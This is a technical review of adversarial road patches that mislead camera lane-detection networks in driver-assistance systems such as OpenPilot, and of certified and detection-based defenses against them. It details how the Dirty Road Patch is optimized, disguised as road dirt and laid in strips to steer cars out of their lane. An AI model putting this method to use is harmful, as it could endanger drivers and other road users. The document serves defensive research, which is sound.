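# Certified and Detection-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Road Patches in Camera Lane Perception

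## How cars see lanes and how a road patch misleads them

Automated lane centering (ALC) is a driver-assistance function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of the detected lane. Tesla, GM, Honda, Toyota and Volvo sell cars with it. It is Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take the wheel at any moment. Most production systems find the lane with a front camera and a neural network trained to detect lane lines.

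Anyone who can change how the road looks can therefore change what the network outputs. An adversarial patch is a bounded image region whose content an attacker chooses freely to change a model's output, and a road patch is one that lies flat on the road surface. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a road patch disguised as a dirty asphalt repair can bend the lane the software detects, so the car steers out of its real lane in about a second. Researchers have built many defenses against adversarial patches, some with a mathematical guarantee, but mostly for image classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel in an image). Whether those defenses help a car depends on how lane software works and what a road patch must do to mislead it.

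### From camera frame to steering wheel

Much of what outsiders know about a complete ALC system comes from OpenPilot, an open-source product from Comma.ai that owners add to an ordinary car by mounting a dashcam-like device. Sato and colleagues describe version 0.7.0, from December 2019, in enough detail to trace a single camera frame through it.

The lane model runs every 50 milliseconds. Software crops each camera frame to a region of interest, roughly the road ahead, which gives the model an input 512 pixels wide and 256 high. The model also takes in 512 numbers it computed from the previous frame, which steadies the output because lane shapes change little between frames. It returns three lines: the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each line consists of 192 points spaced a metre apart ahead of the car, with an uncertainty score for every point and a confidence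 score for the whole line.

The system then fits a third-degree polynomial to the points on each lane line. For the left line, let P be the vector of the points' sideways positions, and let V be the matrix with one row 1, d, d², d³ for each distance d ahead of the car. The least-squares coefficients are (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀP. In the simplest design, the desired path is the average of the left and right curves. OpenPilot also includes the predicted driving path and weights all three lines by confidence. Every point in a least-squares fit affects every coefficient, so a disturbance that moves the points on one stretch of road can change the curve along its whole length.

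A controller uses the desired path, the car's speed and the current steering angle to calculate the steering angle that would follow the path best. The steering moves toward that angle through 100 commands a second, each of which may change the angle by at most 0.25°, for mechanical reasons and for stability. Five commands go out per camera frame, so the angle can change by at most 1.25° in that time. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives.

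So fooling the lane detector in one frame barely changes the car's path, even if the controller outputs a 90° steering command. An attacker has to fool it in many consecutive frames, and each success turns the car a little, which changes the view in later frames. A defense can miss an isolated frame with little effect, as long as it does not miss many in a row.

### What a lane model outputs

Not every lane model returns points along a road as OpenPilot's does, and the differences matter, because a guarantee has to refer to some particular output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, sort lane models into five families:

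- Pixel masks: lane segmentation labels each camera pixel as belonging to a lane line or not, and a later step turns the labelled pixels into curves.
- Row anchors: a row-anchor detector picks, for each of a fixed set of image rows, the horizontal position of each line.
- Line anchors: the model starts from straight candidate lines and predicts how far the real line lies to the side of each.
- Key points: the model finds scattered points on the markings and groups them into lines.
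- Curve parameters: the model outputs the coefficients of a curve directly.

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) places OpenPilot in the curve family and cites a reverse-engineering study that found the Tesla Model S uses segmentation.

### The Dirty Road Patch attack

In 2019, researchers at Tencent used white stickers to lead Tesla's Autopilot along a fake lane on a road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues had the harder goal of pushing a car out of its lane before an attentive driver could react, on a road with real, visible lane lines, where automated lane centering (ALC) is meant to work.

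Sato and colleagues set a distance and a time for that goal. A Toyota RAV4, 2.13 m wide with its mirrors, touches the line of a 3.6 m highway lane after drifting 0.735 m from the centre. On a 2.7 m local-road lane, 0.285 m is enough. They allow the driver 2.5 seconds, the shortest of several official figures for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and react (British guidance uses 3). Those figures describe braking in ordinary driving. Sato and colleagues argue that a driver who has handed over the steering is in a similar position to one whose foot is off the brake, and is probably slower to react. In one simulator study they cite, 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

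The attackers in this scenario have bought or rented the same system the victim uses and worked out its internals. They know the car's steering geometry and have driven the target road once to record the camera's view. The victim drives at the speed limit with clear road ahead.

The patch is designed to look like a road repair. Its base is the colour of asphalt, and the attackers may only lighten pixels to shades of grey, so the pattern looks like dust or white stains. In the main experiments, they may change at most half the pixels, and the pattern must stay darker than the lane paint. Where the patch covers a real lane line, they redraw the line exactly as it was, so a human driver still sees the true lane.

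To choose the pattern, Sato and colleagues optimized over a whole approach instead of a single picture:

1. They warp each recorded frame into a bird's-eye view and paste the current patch onto it, always at the same place on the road.
2. A motion model computes where the car would be after the last steering command, and the software shifts and rotates the bird's-eye image to match.
3. The software warps the image back to the driver's view, crops it and runs the ALC system on it, which yields the steering command for the next frame.
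4. After the last frame they compute how a small change in each patch pixel would bend the desired path, average this over the frames, and update the patch. Frames in which the patch fills more pixels count for more.
5. They force the pattern back within the limits on its appearance, and repeat until the simulated car drifts far enough.

Step 4 needs a quantity whose gradient they can compute. They can't compute one for the controller's steering angle, so they used the slope of the desired path instead. If ρₜ(d) is the path in frame t at distance d ahead, the objective is the sum of ∇ρₜ(d) over all distances and frames, plus a penalty on brightness. The path bends left or right depending on which way the sum is pushed. A heavier penalty makes the patch fainter.

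The main test simulated drives using 40 ten-second clips of real footage from California, half on highways and half on local roads, with the patches added digitally. Attacking each clip once to the left and once to the right gave 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, and began 7 m ahead of the car. At the faintest of three brightness settings, 97.5% of the attacks pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, and at the other two settings all of them did. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, or about 18 camera frames, during which the rate limit lets the steering angle change by about 22° in total.

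Patch length strongly affects how often an attack succeeds, as a comparison with two simpler attacks shows. One optimizes the patch for a single frame under random shifts and viewing angles, a common technique in earlier work on physical attacks. The other draws solid white lines across the same area. The figures are success rates by patch length.

| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
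| Dirty Road Patch | 66% | 82.5% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch optimized for one frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Drawn white lines | 2.5% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

Even with the 12 m patch, the attack succeeds two times in three. A patch 5.4 m wide, centred in a 3.6 m lane, also lies across both real lane lines, so any defense that covers up the patch would cover part of those lines too.

The attack still succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the car strayed by an average of one metre from the path the attackers had planned for. Patches optimized for one version of OpenPilot's lane model worked on other versions 63% of the time. The patch can also be laid in separate strips. Covering the full area takes fifteen strips of 1.8 by 7.2 m, but eight well-chosen strips gave 93.8% success, although the attack took longer, at 1.28 seconds. The researchers estimate that two people can lay one strip in five to ten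 seconds.

To test whether drivers would notice the patch, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people, recruited online, driver's-view images at intervals from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane, and asked whether they would take over. A plain patch without the pattern served as a control. At 2.5 seconds, the last moment at which an average driver could still act in time, fewer than 20% said they would take over when shown the most visible pattern. For the two fainter patterns, the figure was under 15%, about the same as for the plain patch. Even at 1 second, fewer than a quarter chose to take over at the most visible setting. The results suggest that the patch looks harmless, but participants judged still images of one local road and had been screened to be comfortable with ALC there. The study did not measure how drivers react when the wheel starts to turn.

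To test whether the attack still works when printed, the researchers built a 1:12 scale road out of paper and pointed OpenPilot's own camera device at it. For the same frame, the digital attack made OpenPilot output a steering angle of 23.4° to the left, and the printed patch made it output 24.5° to the left. Without the patch, the output was 0.9° to the right. With the printed patch, the angle stayed between 20° and 25° to the left across twelve lighting levels from 15 to 1,210 lux. The researchers did not test daylight brighter than an overcast noon.

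In collision tests in a driving simulator, a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions, though the patch was 70 m long, about twice the length of the longest one in the main test. On a real road, the researchers drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Lane departure warning did not sound because it relies on the same lane model that the attack had corrupted. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never engaged.

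There was no patch on the road in those Camry runs, however. The researchers replaced the lane model's outputs with a sequence recorded in the simulator, because they had no access to a private test track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph. The attack worked in separate tests of the printed patch and the moving car, but the researchers did not drive a real car over a real patch in this study. The study also covers only one product, in versions from 2019 or earlier.

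### From a wrong lane line to a wrong path

In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) tested other models by connecting four published lane models to OpenPilot's controller. They attacked each model on 20 highway drives, once to each side, with patches of 5.4 by 36 m. In their 2022 paper, they measured how far the car strays from the lane centre within one second, over 100 scenarios and with a narrower patch of 3.6 by 36 m. The table lists the results alongside each model's accuracy on clean images, the usual measure in the field. "Pushed out" means the car left the lane on the side the attacker chose.

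| Model (output type) | Accuracy, clean images | Left the lane with no attack | Pushed out by the patch | Mean deviation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (line anchors) | 94% | 20% | 78% | 0.72 m |
| SCNN (pixel masks) | 89% | 30% | 78% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast (row anchors) | 87% | 25% | 75% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet (curve parameters) | 72% | 5% | 48% | 0.38 m |

PolyLaneNet was the least accurate model but held its lane best, while the most accurate model strayed furthest. PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which helps on mostly straight highways. The accuracy score also counts a point as wrong once it is 20 pixels off, but a car can still follow a detected lane that is slightly to one side if it runs parallel to the real one.

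Three of the four models drove badly on this footage even without an attack, probably in part because their training images came from a different dataset. Sato and Chen emphasize a negative correlation between accuracy and deviation on clean frames, which they take as a sign that higher accuracy goes with worse driving. It suggests the opposite, because smaller deviations mean better driving. Under attack the correlation is close to zero, which does support their broader claim that accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

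For defenses, this means that the rate of wrong outputs from the lane model does not give the rate at which cars leave their lanes. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite earlier work on another driving task, in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. In their own tests, however, fake lane lines from a projector steered small research cars off course at walking pace.

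Newer versions of OpenPilot no longer use the design that Sato and colleagues attacked. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, worked with version 0.9.7, in which one network predicts directly from the camera images what the car needs to plan its trajectory, including how sharply to turn. They note that only some patches cause prediction errors that lead to unsafe driving, so instead of using patches they injected errors of the size reported in earlier attack studies directly into the network's output. In simulation, attacks on steering proved hard to counter, though highly alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. Because the experiment covers only what happens after a patch has worked, it leaves open how often a road patch works on the newer network.

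A small perception error can cause a larger error in planning. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, attacked software that builds a map of the road from several cameras as the car drives. A roadside patch or flashlight lowered the map's average precision by at most 9.9% but cut off up to 44% of the targeted routes, because the errors fell at forks and merges, where the software tends to draw a straight road. They reproduced the map errors on a test vehicle.

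A patch can also cause a crash without moving the car out of its lane. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches aimed at networks that plan the whole drive from camera images caused frontal collisions on one recorded drive, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at 0%. The attackers optimized those patches for collisions, so the 0% rates are not evidence that such planners would resist a patch designed to make a lane appear to bend.

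Two recent studies examine lane errors with causes other than road patches. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary shadows, reflections and tyre marks in simulated scenes, without an attacker. These lowered lane models' accuracy by 5.27% on average and the stricter F1 score by 10.49%. In closed-loop runs, where each steering decision changes the next camera view, OpenPilot made wrong decisions that ended in accidents. An alarm that reacts to odd road surfaces will therefore encounter many harmless ones. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with a model's training data so that a chosen pattern in view later shifts, rotates or deletes the detected lanes. Unlike a road patch attack, this requires access to the training data.

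There is little evidence about attacks on lane detection, although the function is widely sold. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicle perception and found three that target lane detection. Most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation. The introduction to *AD²* (2026) likewise describes closed-loop testing of end-to-end driving systems under attack as very limited.

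### Guarantees, tests and adaptive attacks

Some defenses against patches are supported by proofs and others by test results. Both kinds assume a threat model, the exact set of changes an attacker can make, such as altering one rectangle of a stated size anywhere in the image. Let x be a clean camera image, A(x) the set of all images the attacker can make from it under the threat model, and f the lane system with its defense built in.

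Certified recovery is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x), so the detected lane stays the same whatever the attacker prints. Certified detection is weaker because it proves only that, for every x′ in A(x), either the output stays the same or the defense raises an alarm. The attacker cannot change the detected lane unnoticed but may still be able to set off the alarm at will, leaving the car without a detected lane.

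An empirical defense is supported by tests against known attacks rather than by a proof. Sato and colleagues tried five such defenses, all of which alter the image before the model receives it, and none stopped the patch without impairing normal driving. A defense that passed would still have needed testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. For example, an attacker who knows that the system blurs its input can optimize a pattern that works after blurring.

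A proof settles that question within its threat model because it covers every pattern the model allows, but it offers no protection outside that model. The usual model assumes one small rectangle, which fits the Dirty Road Patch poorly because the patch can be 36 m long, lie across both lane lines, or come in eight separate pieces.

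## How large a road patch appears to the camera

Proofs of robustness against patches assume that the patch covers at most a set share of the image, typically 0.5% to 2.4% of its pixels. A patch on the road has a fixed size in metres, but the number of pixels it fills changes from frame to frame. Whether a proof covers it therefore depends on the camera, the distance and the part of the picture that the lane model receives.

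### From metres to pixels

The pinhole camera model converts positions in metres to positions in pixels by treating the lens as a single point through which every ray of light passes. *Pinhole Camera Model*, an online explainer, gives the standard equations. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels to the right of the image's central point and f·Y/Z pixels below it, where f is the focal length in pixels. A longer focal length therefore magnifies the scene.

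Now suppose that the road is flat and the camera looks parallel to it from a height h. Every point on the road then has Y = h, and points very far away approach the horizon, which runs through the central point. A road point at distance Z therefore appears

v = f·h/Z

pixels below the horizon. Doubling the distance halves v.

A strip of width W lying across the road at distance Z appears f·W/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera is at height h above the road and the strip appears v pixels below the horizon, then f/Z = v/h, so the strip's width in pixels is also (W/h)·v. Its width in the image is therefore proportional to its distance below the horizon, whatever the focal length.

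A patch runs from a near edge at distance Z₁ to a far edge at Z₂, which appear v₁ and v₂ pixels below the horizon. Adding up the widths of all the rows between them gives its area in pixels:

area = (W/2h)·(v₁² − v₂²) = (f²·h·W/2)·(1/Z₁² − 1/Z₂²)

In the right-hand form, the 1/Z₂² term is tiny for a long patch, so the area is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance to the near edge.

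### The Dirty Road Patch in a single frame

Sato and colleagues attacked footage from Comma.ai's EON dashcam, which records 20 frames a second, according to *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018). Comma.ai's *calib challenge*, a public contest to estimate a dashcam's direction from its video, gives the focal length as 910 pixels. *camerad*, an unofficial guide to OpenPilot's camera software, gives the frame size as 1164 by 874 pixels, although it lists a different sensor chip for the older device than Schäfer and colleagues do. The other two values are assumptions: a camera height of 1.22 m, which is plausible for a windscreen mount, and a horizon at mid-height, 437 pixels above the bottom edge.

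With these values, f·h is about 1,110, so the bottom row of the frame shows the road 2.5 m ahead. When the 5.4 by 36 m Dirty Road Patch begins 7 m from the car, its near edge is 159 pixels below the horizon and 702 pixels wide. Its far edge, 43 m away, is 26 pixels below and 114 pixels wide. The patch covers about 54,000 pixels, or 5.3% of the frame.

Shortening the patch from 36 m to 12 m barely reduces its share of the frame, which falls to 4.7%, but the 12 m patch succeeded only two-thirds as often. The extra 24 m add few pixels at the start but keep the pattern in view for many more frames, which probably explains much of the difference. The share of a single frame that a patch covers is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

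The share of the frame that a patch fills also depends on the camera. For cameras with the same frame proportions and mounting height, it grows with the square of the ratio of focal length to frame width. That ratio is 0.78 for the EON. *BADAS-3.0* (2026), a paper on a single-camera driving model, lists ratios of 0.79 for the public driving dataset nuScenes, 1.08 for Waymo's, and 0.48 to 0.60 for the wider-angle cameras behind its own training footage. The same patch at the same distance would fill 2% of the frame at a ratio of 0.48 and 10% at 1.08.

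The same patch can fill very different shares of the image in two cameras on one device. On a newer Comma.ai model, the main road camera and the wide camera both have frames of 1928 by 1208 pixels, but their focal lengths are 2,648 and 567 pixels, according to *camerad*. The patch at 7 m would fill about 20% of the main camera's image and 0.9% of the wide camera's. A claim that a defense handles "2% patches" is therefore hard to relate to patches on a real road unless the camera is specified.

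Errors in the assumed values matter less. The share at 7 m is proportional to camera height, so a mount at 1.3 m gives 5.7% instead of 5.3%. Camera angle also varies between installations, according to the *calib challenge*. One degree of tilt moves the horizon by 16 pixels, which changes how much near road the frame shows but hardly changes the size of a patch 7 m away.

### An outline that changes every frame

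At 45 mph the car covers about a metre between frames. The patch fills 5.3% of the image when its near edge is 7 m away, 7.3% at 6 m, 10.6% at 5 m, 16.5% at 4 m and 27% at 3 m. When the near edge reaches the bottom of the image, the patch fills about 35%.

The area formula needs a correction in those last frames. Closer than 4.2 m, a 5.4 m strip is wider than the frame, so the image cuts off its sides. Without the correction, the formula would give 41%.

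After that, the patch's share of the image hardly changes, because the near part accounts for most of the patch's pixels and more of the patch keeps coming into view. Sato and colleagues found that the complete patch was visible only in roughly the first four frames. A typical successful attack lasts about 18 frames, and for most of them the patch fills about one third of the image. A defense that can handle only 5.3% coverage therefore protects only the first frame.

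Perspective turns the rectangular patch on the road into a trapezoid in the image, 702 pixels wide at the bottom, 114 at the top and 133 high. Most proofs assume an upright rectangle or square. A proof for rectangles has to allow for the smallest upright rectangle that contains the trapezoid, which covers 9.2% of the frame, 1.7 times as much as the patch itself.

The trapezoid also moves within the image when the car drifts or turns. If the car drifts sideways by 0.735 m, enough to touch the lane line on a highway, the near edge of a patch 7 m away shifts by 96 pixels and the far edge by 16, so the trapezoid slants. Hills and dips break the flat-road assumption, and they matter most near the horizon, where a few pixels cover many metres of road.

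The ratio of patch width to lane width stays the same at any distance and with any camera. The patch is wider than the lane, so both lane lines run inside it in every image row it occupies.

### What cropping does

OpenPilot's 512 by 256 model input is a crop of about an eighth of the EON's camera image, kept at the original scale. The horizon is about 48 pixels below the crop's top edge, which leaves 208 rows of road. The crop removes most of the sky and the roadside, along with any road closer than 5.3 m.

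Cropping removes little of the patch, so the patch takes up a much larger share of the model input than of the full frame. At 7 m, the Dirty Road Patch covers 5.3% of the frame but 38% of the input, even though the crop trims its nearest corners. Two frames later, its near edge has passed the bottom of the crop, and it covers about 58% of the input. Most of the rest of the input is sky and roadside.

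For lane detection, the number of rows a patch covers may matter more than its area. At 7 m the patch covers 133 of the 208 road rows, or 64%. Once its near edge leaves the crop, it covers 87%. A defense that hides the whole patch would then leave the model only the lane markings in the 27 rows just below the horizon, more than 40 m ahead.

The smaller shapes grow in the same way. At 7 m, a single strip of 1.8 by 7.2 m covers 1.4% of the frame but 11% of the model input, and a 1 m square covers 0.24% of the frame and 1.8% of the input. Because of the crop, the square peaks at about 4% of the input and then slides out of view, whereas in the full frame it keeps growing until it reaches the bottom edge.

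Other software crops differently. *comma 1M*, a large collection of drives recorded by Comma.ai's customers, mixes several generations of camera with different resolutions and fields of view, and OpenPilot resamples these pictures to a standard geometry before the model receives them. Newer versions of OpenPilot also give the model a second, wider view at half the magnification, in which the patch at 7 m takes up about 10%. When Sato and Chen tested four other lane models, they adjusted the size and field of view of the driving footage to resemble each model's training pictures, so the patch's share of the picture differs there too.

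PilotNet, NVIDIA's network for steering from camera images, takes a cropped image as input. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the software assumes flat ground, puts the top of the crop at the horizon and chooses the bottom so that it spans 7.6 m of road. A 5.4 m wide patch that reaches the bottom edge fills 71% of that row and narrows toward the horizon, so it can cover at most 36% of the crop, whatever the camera's height or focal length.

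A proof concerns a particular model's output, so the relevant patch size is the share of that model's input the patch covers. For OpenPilot, that share is at least 38%.

### Several pieces instead of one

Sato and colleagues chose the eight strips that could replace the full patch by dividing its area into a grid of strip-sized cells, running the optimization, and keeping the cells where the pattern had changed the road surface most.

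The grid has three columns and five rows. In the first frame, a cell in the nearest row covers 1.4% of the image, a cell in the next row 0.25%, and a cell in the farthest row 0.02%. Eight cells together can cover from 0.35% to 5.1% of the image, depending on which ones the attacker picks. Some layouts cover fewer pixels in total than the single patches assumed in certification proofs.

The eight pieces still fall outside proofs that assume a single patch, because a defense that hides one piece leaves seven in view. Drawing one rectangle around all the pieces restores the single-patch assumption, but if they include cells from the corners of the grid, the rectangle is as large as the one around the full patch, 9.2% of the frame. The alternative is a proof that covers eight regions at once, but even this coarse grid allows 6,435 ways of choosing eight cells from fifteen, and a real attacker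 could also shift the pieces off the grid.

### Road sizes against certified sizes

Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) also tested a small patch in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*. They represented a physical patch of roughly 3 by 3 feet with a square of 100 by 100 pixels at the bottom of a 512 by 288 image, which is 6.8% of the picture, and shrank the square with distance.

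That equivalence seems to overstate how much of the image a 3-foot square covers. Under the projection formulas, a flat square's height in the image is h/(Z + W) times the width of its near edge, where h is the camera's height and Z + W is the distance to the square's far edge. The square looks as tall as it is wide only if its far edge is no farther away than the camera is high. With the EON, a 3-foot square at the very bottom of the frame would be 327 pixels wide and 116 high, and would cover 3.2% of the frame. A patch that is square in the image therefore represents a piece of road longer than 3 feet.

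The 5.4 by 36 m patch covers more than 2.4% of the whole EON frame once its near edge is within about 10 m. The single strip does so within 5.5 m, and the 1 m square within 3 m. The large patch passes 2.4% of the model input much earlier, at about 27 m.

The patch sizes that defenses usually certify are large enough to cover a road patch about 1 m square, at least until the car is almost on top of it. The Dirty Road Patch experiments offer no evidence that a patch that small can steer a car out of its lane, because the shortest patch in their comparison of lengths was 12 m long and 5.4 m wide. The image shares below assume a patch centred in front of the EON.

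| Patch on the road | Share of frame, near edge at 7 m | Share of frame, near edge at 4 m | Share of frame, near edge at 2.5 m | Share of OpenPilot's model input, near edge at 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 36 m | 5.3% | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| 3.6 × 36 m | 3.6% | 11% | 27% | 28% |
| 1.8 × 7.2 m | 1.4% | 4.9% | 13% | 11% |
| 1 × 1 m | 0.24% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Usual size in published certificates | 0.5–2.4% | 0.5–2.4% | 0.5–2.4% | 0.5–2.4% |

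## Certificates for image classifiers

Most published certificates against patches concern image classification, in which a model gives a whole picture one label, such as "dog" or "speed limit 50". Nearly all of them use one of two methods. The first cuts the picture into fragments, has a model label each one and counts the votes. The second masks parts of the picture and checks whether the label stays the same. Researchers have tested both methods on photographs and traffic signs. Any conclusion about lane lines has to be inferred from those tests and from the size of a road patch.

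### Voting over slices of the picture

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced derandomized smoothing. A neural network predicts the image's label from one vertical slice s pixels wide, with the rest of the image blanked out. The network repeats this at every horizontal position, with slices that run off one edge continuing at the other, so an image w pixels wide yields w slices. The output is the label predicted for the most slices.

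A patch m pixels wide overlaps at most Δ = m + s − 1 slices of width s. The patch doesn't change the pixels in the other slices, so their votes stay the same whatever the attacker prints. In the worst case, all Δ affected votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2Δ. A label that leads by more than 2Δ votes therefore still wins. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes, slices of 4 pixels and a patch of 5 pixels give Δ = 8, so the leading label needs a margin of more than 16 votes out of 32.

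Earlier smoothing methods classified random samples of pixels and could only estimate the vote shares. Levine and Feizi had 32 slices to classify, so they could count every vote, which makes the proof exact. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the defended model labels correctly and for which the proof holds. It was 57.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 13.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the defended model labeled 44.6% of clean pictures correctly.

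The network was the weak point because it had to recognize an object from a narrow slice. Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, switched to vision transformers, which split a picture into tiles and can skip the blank ones. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, certified accuracy rose to 38.3%, with 69.3% accuracy on clean pictures. Widening the slices from 19 to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2%, within three points of an undefended network's, and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

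This argument is hard to apply to road patches because they are so large. When the Dirty Road Patch begins 7 m ahead, its near edge is wider than OpenPilot's 512-pixel model input, so it overlaps every vertical slice. Horizontal slices also fail, because the patch covers 133 of the 256 rows, which makes Δ more than half the votes, and no lead can then be larger than 2Δ. A single 1.8 by 7.2 m strip of the patch is about 80 rows high at that distance, so with 19-pixel horizontal slices the leading label would need a margin of about 200 votes out of 256. A 1 m square would require a margin of about 80.

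### Masks that cover every possible patch

Masking keeps most of the picture and hides a small region. Nobody knows in advance where the patch is, so the defense needs a covering mask set. Let R be the set of regions that the threat model allows the attacker to fill, and M the set of masks. M covers R if

for every region r in R, at least one mask m in M hides all of r.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) show how to build such a set in *PatchCleanser*. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, successive masks start s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart, where the brackets mean rounding up, and each mask is p + s − 1 pixels wide. Each mask is then wide enough to hide any patch that starts between its own start and the start of the next mask, so at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch and six masks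 per side, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide, so it hides four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks requires larger ones, which make the picture harder to recognize.

Certified detection needs only one round of masking, as in Minority Reports, a defense that predates PatchCleanser. In the simplest version, the model labels the unmasked image and every masked copy, and the defense raises an alarm if any label differs. Suppose a clean image keeps its label y under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked image's label. One of the masks hides the whole patch, so that masked copy is identical to the clean image under the same mask and still gets the label y. This differs from the unmasked image's new label, so the defense raises an alarm.

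An attacker can still trigger that alarm at will, so Xiang and colleagues aimed to recover the correct label instead. However, most of the masked copies still contain the patch, so the correct label may be in the minority.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser finds the right answer with a second round of masks:

1. Label the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set on top of it, one at a time. If all the resulting two-mask labels match the dissenting label, return it.
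3. If no dissenting label passes step 2, return the majority label.

The guarantee requires the model to label the clean image correctly under every combination of two masks, including a mask combined with itself, which counts as a single mask. Because one of the masks hides the patch, this condition rules out a wrong label from any of the three steps.

- Step 1 cannot return a wrong label, because the copy under m* gets the label y and breaks any agreement on something else.
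- Step 2 cannot return a wrong label either. Whatever the first mask, adding m* on top hides the patch and leaves a clean picture under two masks, which gets the label y. A wrong dissenting label therefore always meets a contradiction.
- Step 3 could only go wrong if the majority were wrong. In that case m* would be among the dissenters, every second mask on top of it would give y, and step 2 would already have returned y.

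Checking the condition takes one prediction for each pair of different masks and one for each single mask. With six masks per side, there are 36 masks and 630 pairs, so the check takes 666 predictions.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly labels 83.9% of clean images, compared with 84.8% for the same network undefended. Its certified accuracy is 66.4% for a square patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy for a 2% patch is 96.4%, so much of the loss on the full benchmark comes from the difficulty of telling similar classes apart.

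Certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. A road patch can be larger than both, since the Dirty Road Patch already fills 38% of OpenPilot's model input from 7 m away.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from thin lines to squares. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all those rectangles and 68.2% against squares alone. It was 45.8% against two 1% squares anywhere in the picture and 63.2% against one 2% square. To withstand K patches, the model has to be right under every combination of 2K masks. The Dirty Road Patch also works as eight separate pieces, which would require checking combinations of 16 masks, and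 a set of 36 masks has more than seven billion of them.

### What a certificate means for a received frame

A tester issues a certificate for a picture that is known to be clean and has a known correct label. A car's camera frame has no label and may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee results for individual pictures in the wild. Their 62.1% figure estimates how often the guarantee would hold after deployment.

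Symmetry closes part of this gap. If a patched frame and its clean original differ only inside one allowed region, each is within one patch of the other. A defense can therefore make all 666 predictions on the received frame and check whether they match the model's plain label. If they all match, the double-masking proof applies to every picture within one patch of the received frame, including the clean frame. The output is then provably the label the clean frame would have received, although that label may be wrong even without an attack.

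A successful attack always fails this check if the clean frame would have passed it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this in *MRCert*. The mask that hides the patch makes the attacked and clean frames identical, so the masked copy keeps the clean label, which differs from the label of the unmasked attacked frame. On the road, the check would therefore work as an alarm. PatchCleanser may recover the right label after the alarm, but this can't be proved from the received frame.

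The single-mask check needs only 36 masked predictions, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The absence of an alarm rules out a changed label only if the clean frame would keep its label under every mask, and nobody can test that on a frame that may be patched. Suppose one mask makes the model classify a clean 50 km/h sign as 100, and an attacker puts the patch under that mask and designs it so that the model also outputs 100 for the unmasked picture and all the other masked copies. The check then raises no alarm because all the labels agree.

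HiCert, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, targets these inconsistent pictures. It also raises an alarm when a masked copy agrees with the plain label but the model's confidence in it is below a threshold. A clean picture qualifies for the guarantee if every wrong label that a mask produces has low confidence. If an attacker then adds a patch, the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the same label and confidence as before, because the attacker controls nothing in that copy. So if the patch makes the plain label wrong, the copy either disagrees with that label or agrees with low confidence, and both raise the alarm.

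Against a 2% patch, with the threshold at 0.8, HiCert raised certified detection on ImageNet from 69.3% to 82.0%, close to the network's full accuracy of 82.5%. On GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs, it raised certified detection from 74.3% to 91.7%. But it also raised false alarms on ImageNet, from 16.0% of correctly labelled clean images with the single-mask check to 48.6%. If the rate carried over to road scenes, even 16% would mean about three false alarms a second at 20 frames a second.

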